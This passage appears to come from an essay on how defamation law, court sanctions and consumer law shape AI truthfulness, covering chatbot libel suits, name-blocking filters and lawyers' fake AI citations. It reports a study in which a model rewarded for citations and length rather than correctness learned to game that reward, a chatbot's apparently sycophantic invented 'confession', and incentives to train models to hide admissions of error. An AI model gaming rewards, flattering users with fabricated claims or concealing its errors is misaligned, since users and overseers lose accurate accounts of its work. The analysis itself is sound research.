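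The same article reports that Microsoft's AI search combined information about a man named Battle with information about a similarly named man who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to levy war against the United States. A court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so it may never produce a judgment that other victims could cite or publicity that would worry other developers.

### Reasonable care, by the industry's own standard

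A private person suing for defamation in the United States usually has to show that the defendant was at least negligent. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it hallucinated. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it was, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters didn't call anyone to contradict that.

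Goldman objects that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the standard by which the court judges it. If no leading developer checks its model's statements about individuals, omitting the check is normal practice. The court also gave credit for a general effort to reduce hallucination, which a company can demonstrate with test scores. Evans and colleagues instead propose a standard based on whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised that the particular statement was likely to be false.

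A better-prepared plaintiff could point to the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. If ChatGPT had summarised the unopened complaint a second time, it would quite possibly have accused a different person of something else. If a second run costs a few cents and catches many invented accusations, a jury might decide that a reasonable developer would pay for it whenever an answer accuses a named person of a crime. Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* notes Volokh's argument that private individuals should be able to recover proven losses for this sort of negligent design. A ruling to that effect would give developers an incentive for a kind of honesty, because it would penalise them when their models make accusations without grounds.

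### Knowledge, and reasons to avoid it

Public figures face a harder test because they must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that knowledge.

Actual malice is the part of defamation law that most resembles a rule about honesty, because it depends on what the speaker knew. But the knowledge that counts is that of the company's employees. Suppose a model consistently gave the right answer about a politician when asked neutrally, but made a false accusation when a hostile user pressed for one. Ren and colleagues would call that a lie, but as courts have applied actual malice so far, it would make no difference unless somebody at the company knew. Walters lost on this point too,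 because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

A company is fairly safe until somebody complains. Volokh argues that if a company learns that its software keeps producing a specific falsehood about someone and doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it, a court could find actual malice. Both pending American cases against Google by public figures rely on this argument. Google's legal department received notices from Starbuck in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Keene alleges that Google privately apologised to him in 2025, yet its overviews still contained false claims about him in September 2026.

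Correcting a false claim after notice is far better than ignoring it, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. It helps people who search for themselves, take screenshots and can afford a lawyer, and even they may struggle to reach the company. When the Munich publishers wrote to Google's address for complaints, they received an automatic-sounding reply telling them to use an online form instead. They did, but eight days after their first letter the overview was substantially the same. Google asked for more information two weeks after that.

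It is also unclear what a notice covers. Google's AI allegedly produced a different story about Starbuck almost every time, including a fictitious ex-wife, an invented military career and a shooting. Adams didn't know which falsehoods Starbuck's notices identified, and assumed in Starbuck's favour that they might have listed the same ones. If a court later decides that a notice covers only the exact claims in it, a model that invents a new criminal accusation for every user will carry less legal risk for its developer than one that repeats the same accusation, which would reward the inconsistency that repeated testing is meant to expose.

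The actual malice standard also gives developers a reason not to look for errors. Suppose a developer expects that an audit of its model's answers about 100,000 public figures would find serious false accusations against 1,000 of them. Without the audit, it would fix only the answers about the 20 people who complain. With the audit, it might fix 700, but it would then have a list of 300 people whom it knows its model falsely accuses. Any of them could obtain that list in discovery, so the audit would arguably worsen the company's legal position even though it made the model much more truthful.

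Wilful ignorance protects a company only up to a point. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, although merely failing to investigate does not. That case concerned a newspaper that had avoided interviewing a key witness. A Georgia court counted OpenAI's general work on hallucination strongly in its favour. Under these rulings, a company's safest course may be to measure and reduce its overall error rate while learning as little as possible about individual errors. The incentive is better when the plaintiff is a private figure, who needs to prove only negligence, because an audit is evidence of care.

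### The chatbot's confession

Starbuck asked Google's AI about its own conduct and, unusually, offers its replies as evidence. According to one reply, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Another described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

Google replied that Starbuck can't call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on what it says. It also suggested that leading questions had produced the AI's admission of bias. Adams kept both of the AI's statements in the case. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether a claim is possible, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. Adams thought it possible that the AI had counted its users correctly and had accurate information about its own design, and left that question for discovery.

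The replies are probably very weak evidence of what happened. A language model can't read records of its past conversations unless somebody gives it a tool for doing so. It also can't look up who designed it and why, just as ChatGPT couldn't open Riehl's link. The precise count of 2,843,917 looks invented, like the forty-one repairs a week. Sycophancy could explain the confession of bias, since Starbuck was plainly looking for one.

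They still had practical value. Adams used the figure of 2.8 million to infer that people other than Starbuck had received the statements, and cited the supposed bias as support for actual malice. Discovery is expensive and intrusive, so a developer has a clear interest in preventing its model from writing such things. The simplest way is to train the model never to discuss its own errors, biases or design.

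Some of that training would make the model more honest. A model with no grounds for a confession shouldn't make one, and "I have no record of other conversations" is a better answer. But a rater working quickly might penalise every reply that admits a fault, and the model would then also learn to hide well-founded admissions, such as that it couldn't open a document or that its previous answer was wrong. Admissions like these helped OpenAI win in Georgia, so a well-advised developer would want to keep them and remove only the invented ones. That takes more care than penalising every admission, and whether developers take that care may depend on whether other courts follow Adams or exclude such evidence.

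### Leaving names out

A developer can also prevent false statements about a person by stopping its model from mentioning that person at all. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor against whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation of sexual harassment. The filter also blocked the name David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

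Blocking a name is an easy and reliable way to stop false statements about a person, but it also stops true ones. A user who asked who had exposed the Australian bribery scandal could no longer get Hood's name, even though he would have wanted people to know that he exposed it. The filter also blocked answers about everyone else called Brian Hood. It stops well-documented facts as readily as guesses, so a blocked answer does not mean the model was unsure.

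Blocks can also fail to stop false statements. In Starbuck's earlier dispute with Meta, the company's chatbot had linked him to the Capitol riot. After he sued, a senior Meta executive apologised publicly and said that the company's first fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The two sides settled four months after he filed, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement may have been good for him, but it did little for people with smaller audiences.

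A less visible version is to train a system to avoid naming anyone it might confuse with somebody else. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that liability will make answer engines more cautious and that businesses with an ambiguous identity will stop appearing in their answers. A small firm with a common name might then lose customers and have no one to sue for defamation, because no one had made a false statement about it.

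In Europe, people can also challenge false statements under data protection law. In March 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received 21 years in prison. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number of children. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase errors without delay. Holmen doesn't need to show that anybody else read the answer or that it damaged his reputation.

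The accuracy principle therefore covers much more than defamation does, including errors as small as a wrong birthday. But it may push developers towards the same remedy, which is blocking false information. In an earlier noyb complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it. noyb objects that blocking hides the false data from users but leaves it in the model.

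### Falsehoods the law does not reach

Defamation law protects identifiable people, so it gives groups much less protection. Suppose the chatbot tells the shop owner that most bicycle repairers in the region use stolen parts. Each repairer may lose business, but none can easily show that the claim was about him. American courts look mainly at the size of the group. In 1952, a federal court in New York let members of a group of 25 salesmen sue over a book's insulting claims about a department store's staff, but not members of a group of 382 saleswomen. A company whose chatbot spreads falsehoods about a profession or a nationality therefore faces almost no risk of defamation liability.

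Flattering falsehoods carry even less risk of a defamation suit. If a chatbot credits an accountant with a qualification she never earned, her reputation improves, so she has no grounds to sue. A client harmed by relying on the false statement would need a different kind of claim. A developer could therefore reduce its defamation risk without making its model more truthful. If the model makes 100 errors about people, 50 damaging and 50 flattering, training could make all 100 flattering, which would stop the defamation suits but leave the model's measured accuracy unchanged.

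Misleading true statements are harder to classify. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a businessman, Sergii Grybniak, whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but never ruled that he had committed fraud, and he settled without admitting anything. Grybniak is suing Google and xAI because their systems reported that a federal court had found him responsible for deception. That report is an ordinary false statement, and newspapers often face suits over the same mistake.

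Suppose the systems had reported only that the Commission charged Grybniak with fraud and that he paid a $100,000 penalty. Both statements are true, but most readers would conclude that he had been found guilty. Many American states recognise defamation by implication, but courts often want evidence that the speaker intended or endorsed the false impression, and it is unclear what that would mean for a chatbot. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has reason to train its model to stick to the wording of official documents. This would prevent the error about the court ruling, but the model could still mislead readers by leaving out other true statements.

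The dead have no defamation claim in the United States or England, and their relatives generally can't sue on their behalf. German law gives some protection to the memory of the dead, but the GDPR doesn't cover dead people. A chatbot can therefore invent a crime for a nineteenth-century scientist, or for somebody who died last month, with almost no legal risk to its developer, although the lie about the recent death may cause a family great pain.

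### How far liability should go

A defender of the present law would reply that none of these gaps is a defect, because defamation law exists to protect reputations and its exceptions exist to protect speech. The US Supreme Court introduced the actual malice requirement in 1964, after an Alabama official had won $500,000 from the *New York Times* over minor errors in an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement. The court reasoned that people who debate public affairs will sometimes get facts wrong, and will avoid saying true things if every error could ruin them.

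The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* argues that this danger is greater for AI because an editor can read every sentence before a newspaper prints it, but no developer can read everything its model writes. Developers would have to use broad restrictions instead, perhaps blocking whole subjects.

A simple calculation supports the worry. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 statements about misconduct by officials, of which 990 are true and ten are false. Each statement earns the developer €0.10, or €100 in total, and each false one costs it an average of €50 in legal claims, or €500 in total. The developer does best to refuse the subject, because it pays for the errors but earns only a small share of what the true statements are worth to the public. If each true statement is worth €5 to the public, the refusal costs the public €4,950 and prevents harm worth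 perhaps a tenth of that.

The result changes if checking is cheap. Suppose the developer can compare each accusation with its sources for 2 cents and catch nine of the ten errors. It then spends €20 on checks and €50 on the remaining error, and keeps about €30, so it has no reason to stop answering questions on the subject. Whether liability leads developers to answer carefully or not at all depends a good deal on the cost of such checks, which has little to do with defamation law.

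The Munich judges held that AI Overviews, unlike ordinary search results, are not essential for navigating the internet. If Google stopped generating overviews about disputed companies, users could still follow the links and read the accusations and the replies. This argument is stronger for search than for chatbots, whose users may never see a list of links.

Volokh's position is that a company should be liable for specific falsehoods once it has been told about them. This would restrict much less speech than liability for every error, but it invites abuse by people with something to hide. A builder who cheated his customers could send a notice denying it, and a company that receives thousands of notices a week would find it cheaper to delete the claim than to investigate. PPC Land reports that German businesses already systematically use EU rules on illegal content to get online reviews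 removed.

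## Fake legal citations: what sanctions deter

A lawyer who files a chatbot's text in court has to give a copy to the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find fault with it. Court filings in the United States rely heavily on earlier decisions, and each citation gives the volume and page where the decision starts. If a chatbot invented the case, the opposing lawyer will find a different case there, or nothing. The lawyer who signed the filing is responsible for it, and the judge can impose a penalty without a separate lawsuit. Few other false AI statements are so likely to be caught. A person defamed by a chatbot, for example, may never see the answer. If penalties make people careful about AI output, the effect should therefore show up in court filings.

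Opponents can also earn money by checking citations. Judges now order lawyers to compensate opponents for time spent contesting fake citations, and these orders account for the largest payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500. Judges check too, and in a Pennsylvania case the judge's own staff caught the invented material (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2026).

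The arrangement works less well when neither side reads what it files. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed the lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides were using AI to argue it.

### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became famous with Mata v. Avianca, which Charlotin describes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. A man sued Avianca over an injury, and the airline asked a New York federal court to dismiss the claim. His lawyers' research subscription gave them little access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that don't exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies. ChatGPT had also written the copies,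 which cited more fake cases.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had misled the court after the citations were questioned. So from the beginning, the penalty was partly for what the lawyers did after someone caught the error.

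Even looking up a case can mislead if the database contains a fake opinion. Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his ruling as an exhibit, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, both added its full text. They removed it within days and now put warnings on real decisions that discuss fake ones.

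The software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. By May 2025, Charlotin had recorded 116 cases in 12 countries, so Willison (2025) called his earlier assumption naive.

### What the case count measures

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He makes some exceptions for cases in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. He doesn't try to cover every fake citation, so the database leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that a judge noticed but didn't write about. Many entries record only a warning, not a punishment.

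The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

By 19 October the total had reached 2,203, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 10 October version. It counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 158 of the 587 record a sum above $1. The median of those sums is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, though they include both fines and payments to opponents.

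The rise in cases doesn't prove that fines are ineffective, though some judges think small ones are and have imposed larger ones for that reason. The number of cases would also rise if lawyers were becoming more careful but using AI much more. Suppose lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in 2025 and 300,000 in 2026, and courts caught fake citations in 0.2% of them in 2025 and 0.12% in 2026. The number of cases would rise from 200 to 360, almost exactly the rise in the database, even though the risk per document had fallen by 40%.

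Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, but use of AI in court has clearly grown. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* cites a study of federal courts that found AI-generated text in roughly 18% of sampled complaints by early 2026, up from almost none before ChatGPT. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. It estimates that about 14% of the complaints these plaintiffs wrote without a court form show signs of AI drafting.

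The table above slightly supports the view that deterrence works. Charlotin added about five cases a day both before and after May 2026, so the pace has been roughly flat for most of a year in which AI use was probably still rising. But the flat pace may only reflect how many decisions one person can record. He told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that keeping up was starting to feel like too much. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give far better evidence than any count of lawyers who were caught.

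### Whether it pays to skip the check

The four-factor comparison shows how weak the usual penalty is. Take a lawyer who can save two hours, worth $600, by not checking a brief that contains an invented case. Suppose the opponent or the judge notices it 60% of the time. Attribution is certain, because the lawyer signed. Going by the database, put the chance that the court then orders a payment at 27%, and take the median of $3,000. The expected loss is

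0.6 × 1 × 0.27 × $3,000 = $486

so the lawyer does slightly better by not checking. The result reverses if the loss includes the damage to the lawyer's reputation and the clients who leave. If all that comes to $20,000, the expected loss is $3,240.

A lawyer doesn't know beforehand whether a brief contains an invented case, so the quality of the tool matters as well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model, released between 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early versions invented about 25% of their citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, a later model, invented 6.57%. These figures include real citation numbers attached to the wrong case name, but not real cases that fail to support the argument.

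If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake at GPT-5.1's rate and a 22% chance at the best GPT-4o rate. Multiplying these by the $3,240 gives expected losses of about $2,400 and $710, so checking is worth two hours in both cases. With a tool that invented only one citation in 200, the expected loss would be about $310, and checking would no longer be worth two hours. A better tool therefore weakens the incentive to check. That may be acceptable for invented cases, which would by then be rare, but a lawyer who stops looking cases up also stops finding the other kinds of error that reading them reveals.

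Probably few lawyers do this arithmetic. Liu and colleagues cite several who told judges they hadn't had time to check their citations. A fine can still affect such lawyers, for instance by leading their firms to make checking compulsory.

### Who pays

In these cases the company that made the tool pays nothing. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500, reasoning that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI wrote them. The rule is a sensible way to get lawyers to check, but it also means that a judge doesn't need to find out which tool made the mistake. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers. In most of the others, the use of AI is listed as implied or the tool as unidentified.

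The penalty affects developers only if lawyers respond by buying better tools. Lawyers would need to know which tools make fewer errors, and they can't learn that from the court record. ChatGPT appears there most often, but that may be because it is likely to be among the most widely used tools.

Sanctions sometimes hurt clients who had no part in their lawyer's mistake. ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations* describes an Alabama case in which the court dismissed an appeal because of the lawyer's fake citations. One judge agreed with the result but wrote that such penalties should generally fall on the lawyer rather than the client.

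Sanctions work differently on people without a lawyer, who have no licence to lose and often don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. They also find citations harder to check. American court opinions are public, but the free databases have gaps, and Liu and colleagues report that a commercial search can cost up to $100. In Canada, where a free public database covers nearly all recent decisions, one tribunal remarked that checking takes only a simple search. Making citations easier to check probably helps unrepresented people more than raising the fine, which may only persuade them to give up on AI or on going to court.

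### Errors in tools sold to lawyers

Lawyers can pay for specialised products that search a database of real cases and give the results to a language model, which should make fabrications rarer. Magesh and colleagues tested several of these products in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. Demir contrasts this with an earlier study in which general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. The products have changed since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but such errors still appear in court.

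In April 2026, a federal appeals court decided United States v. Farris, in which the defendant's lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that the tool had cited real cases but invented quotations from them, and that the court gave the defendant a new lawyer. The judges warned that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal technology company. In October 2026, another federal court dealt with filings whose author had copied legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

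Demir's own experiment, also from October 2026, helps explain why a database of real cases isn't enough. Six language models were given 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and had to choose which of five summaries stated what that case decided. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. The models still chose a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those passages. They were mostly small, cheap models running with little reasoning, so the best current systems may do better. Still, the experiment reproduces what happens when a lawyer using such a database asks for a precedent that doesn't exist, and a model that won't abstain offers the nearest real case.

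The same paper tests a remedy that uses decision models, which are language models adapted to give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six text-writing models, chose a wrong summary in 18.4% of all passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, the error rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The combination is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary check, and for a lawyer facing a fine it is surely much worse than that. However, like the safeguard of answering twice, the combination slightly lowers the score on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

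### Real cases that do not support the claim

The errors in Farris and in Demir's experiment were unsupported citations, not invented cases. An unsupported citation refers to a real source that doesn't say what the writer cites it for. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database (42%) include at least one. Mata v. Avianca is mostly remembered for its invented cases, but Charlotin's entry also lists seven real cases that were misrepresented.

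In one example from the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a party to a lawsuit quoted a decision called Deutsch as holding that a party can't decide on its own to delay the exchange of evidence. The case exists, but it concerned a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge couldn't find the quoted sentence in any decision.

Other unsupported citations are much harder to recognise. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An AI system might say yes and cite the federal rule on appeals. The rule exists and does set a 30-day deadline, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when a government agency is a party. Someone who relied on the answer might give up on day 31, with a month left.

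An invented case takes a minute to expose, and nobody can defend it. When a real case doesn't support the claim it is cited for, the opponent has to read the decision and then persuade the judge that the brief misstates it. The offender can claim to have been making an argument, since lawyers have always described precedents in ways that suit their clients. Lawyers have less financial reason to check for these errors because they are less likely to be caught and punished, and these errors also take the longest to check.

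Invented cases and citations that don't support the claims made for them may also need different remedies. In a study at Harvard Law School, Murphy had five language models draft complaints for people without lawyers. The share of invented case law ranged from 5% to over 30% depending on the model, but in most instances the models cited cases for claims the cases didn't support. A developer could eliminate the invented cases by checking each one against a database and still leave most of the unsupported citations in place.

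### What automatic checkers catch

The difference between the two kinds of error would matter less if software could find both. To test whether it can, Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed, and added case summaries written by earlier language models. They then had AI agents check these texts for mistakes by searching legal databases.

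All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5, the most thorough, also caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, while weaker models caught only around half of these errors. GPT-5 found 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers. GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, even though the researchers had put errors in half of the excerpts from briefs, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary filings. Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in Anthropic's own coding agent, was correct in 76% of its flags but missed more errors than GPT-5.

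*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models could tell if the text of a cited source supported the passage citing it. When Verma replaced the source with an unrelated case, 14 model configurations detected the mismatch 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma instead substituted a different page of the same decision, they detected it only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. The models tended to accept any page on the right subject. A wrong page is an imperfect proxy for a misused case, since a lawyer who cites the wrong page may still be right about the law, but the same mistake by a model lets unsupported citations through.

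Suppose a brief has 50 citations, five of them unsupported. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 13% of valid citations. A checker with those rates would catch three of the five errors and raise about six false alarms. That could help a lawyer, who would read about nine cases instead of 50. But its flags would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, so a court would still need a person to read the cited decision.

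### Removing the fake and keeping the claim

After someone exposed the invented cases in their brief, the plaintiffs' lawyers in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, deleted them but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly established. The brief then contained fewer false citations but just as much false or unsupported law, and it was harder to check because the claims no longer had citations. In December 2025, the judge ruled that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up.

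UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* lists a $15,500 fine and more than $94,000 in opponents' legal fees, together the largest sum in the database for an American lawyer. The local lawyer, who had done too little to supervise the case, had to pay 15% of the fees. The court also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The lawyers had broken other rules too, so this case doesn't show what penalty a false correction alone would bring.

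A Delaware lawyer made a similar correction a month later. Five days after he filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees, his opponents reported that it contained invented quotations, and he filed a corrected version the next day. Judge Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. The corrected brief still cited one real case, about spending company money on personal benefits, to support a general claim about the financial interests of company directors and others in positions of trust.

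Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The judge accepted those precautions as a reason to spare the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. This gives firms a good reason to train their staff but less reason to find out whether the training works, since the firm escaped a penalty even though the chair of its AI subcommittee hadn't read the cases.

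Training can push a language model in the same direction. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to make its answers look like a lawyer's work, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. The average number of citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609, and answers became 80% longer. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%.

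Most of that fall happened because the model stopped giving a final answer. It had learned to write until it reached the length limit, which often cut off the answer line. The experiment also used a single training run and a reward that no serious developer would choose, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about commercial products. But in those products too, citations are easy to produce and look like evidence of work, so a person who spends two minutes rating a legal answer may well prefer the one with more citations. Something similar may already be happening in court. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting contained many more citations than others, yet judges dismissed 61% of those complaints, compared with 54% of the rest.

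Sahoo and Shenk also tried a simple safeguard, a program that checks whether a citation has a plausible form. The program found 12 case names in one set of the trained model's answers and passed all of them, including some that look like garbled versions of famous cases. Sahoo and Shenk recommend rewarding only citations that exist in a legal database. That would remove the reason to invent cases, but a model could still earn the reward by citing real cases for claims they don't support. The Delaware lawyer's corrected brief made this error with the case about company money, and such errors are harder to find than invented cases.

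### Penalties that depend on candour

Judges do reward honesty in one respect, since what a lawyer says after an error comes to light often affects the penalty. In Fletcher v. Experian (February 2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In Lnu v. Blanche (June 2026), another appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first asked to correct the filing. It also told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the opponent at once and explain where it came from.

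Lower courts have acted similarly. *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* (Sawicki, 2025) reports a small fine in an order that noted the lawyer's remorse. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

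Lawyers who lie about fake citations fare much worse. A Colorado lawyer discovered his fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, but could avoid most of the suspension by completing probation. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a lawyer whom a federal court had ordered to produce four cases that don't exist. She sent 1,395 pages of other cases and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. The Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely in November 2026, partly for this and partly for neglecting other clients. By her disciplinary hearing, she had paid none of the federal court's $7,500 penalty, so a penalty may cost the offender little even after a judge imposes it.

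A New York lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations told the court in his defence that 90% of his citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judges were unimpressed because he had filed many of the fakes after learning of the problem. They fined him $5,000 for the fake citations. A score of 90% would be excellent on most AI benchmarks, which don't measure what a system does after being told about its errors.

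Reducing sanctions for lawyers who admit errors comes closer to directly rewarding honesty than any of the pressures discussed so far, but it works mainly when the error is likely to be discovered. Suppose admitting an error costs a lawyer $1,000, and staying silent costs $5,000 if somebody finds out. If an invented case has a 60% chance of discovery, silence costs $3,000 on average, so the lawyer does better by admitting it. If an unsupported citation has a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs only $500 on average. The reduction would have to be much larger, or discovery much more likely, before the lawyer gained by admitting the unsupported citation.

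Leniency can also weaken deterrence. If an apology reliably brings the fine down to $500, a careless lawyer has even less reason to spend two hours checking. Judges can limit this by reducing penalties only for a first offence, or only for lawyers who correct the substance of the brief. An apology is easy to write, and the same chatbot could write it, so a better sign of honesty is whether the lawyer went back and read the cases. The lawyers who filed corrections in Oregon and Delaware had not done this.

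Judges sanction lawyers for fake citations and reward them for candour, but neither affects the AI system. If a chatbot warns a lawyer that it hasn't verified a case and the lawyer ignores it, the developer gains nothing from the warning. The warning could even count against the lawyer, who can no longer claim to have trusted the tool.

### What the new court rules require

Several states have decided that penalties after the event aren't enough, and want lawyers to vouch for their citations when they file them:

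| State | What the filer or lawyer must confirm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | The authorities exist and are "accurately cited" | Adopted in May 2026 |
| Texas | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Preliminary approval in June 2026 |
| California | The authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed by the State Bar; comments closed in August 2026 |

All three cover invented cases, but it is less clear how far they cover real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. "Accurately cited" in Florida's rule could mean that the brief describes the decision correctly, or only that the name, volume and page are right. Texas's wording clearly covers a holding that a chatbot made up and attached to a real case, but a lawyer who stretched a real holding well beyond its facts could say that nothing was fabricated. California's proposal has the same ambiguity as Florida's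 rule, since an authority can be "accurate" in its details and still irrelevant. The 30-day appeal deadline would pass any of these tests on a narrow reading, because the rule exists and the answer states it correctly.

Opponents can fairly argue that such rules add little. When American lawyers sign a filing, they already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Properly read, that duty requires citations to support the argument as well as to exist, and judges relied on it in the Delaware case. The federal appeals court that decided Fletcher considered a special certificate for AI use but did not adopt one. A new rule may still help by reminding people of the duty at the right moment, especially those without a lawyer, who may never have heard of it.

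How the rules work in practice will probably depend on what courts have time to check. Software could look up every citation in every filing and list the cases it couldn't find, and a court would need only a few minutes to confirm each one. Checking whether a case supports the claim it is cited for would take longer, because today's tools would flag many sound citations and somebody would have to read each flagged case. A busy court is likely to check that the cases in every filing exist and leave it to opponents to check whether they support the claims, which opponents will do when enough money is at stake.

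## Consumer protection and liability to misled users

When a chatbot invents a case for a lawyer, the other side profits from finding it, but nobody checks the advice that the bicycle shop owner receives. If that advice costs her money, she can complain to a consumer protection agency or sue. Her chances depend a good deal on whether the company or its chatbot made the statement that misled her. Consumer law has long governed companies' claims about their products, but it offers much less help when the product itself makes the false statement.

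A company can respond to legal pressure by warning users that answers may be wrong, by having the chatbot refuse to answer, or by improving the answers. Companies will usually choose the cheapest option, but only improving the answers helps someone who needs one.

### What companies may claim in advertisements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in 1983. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive.

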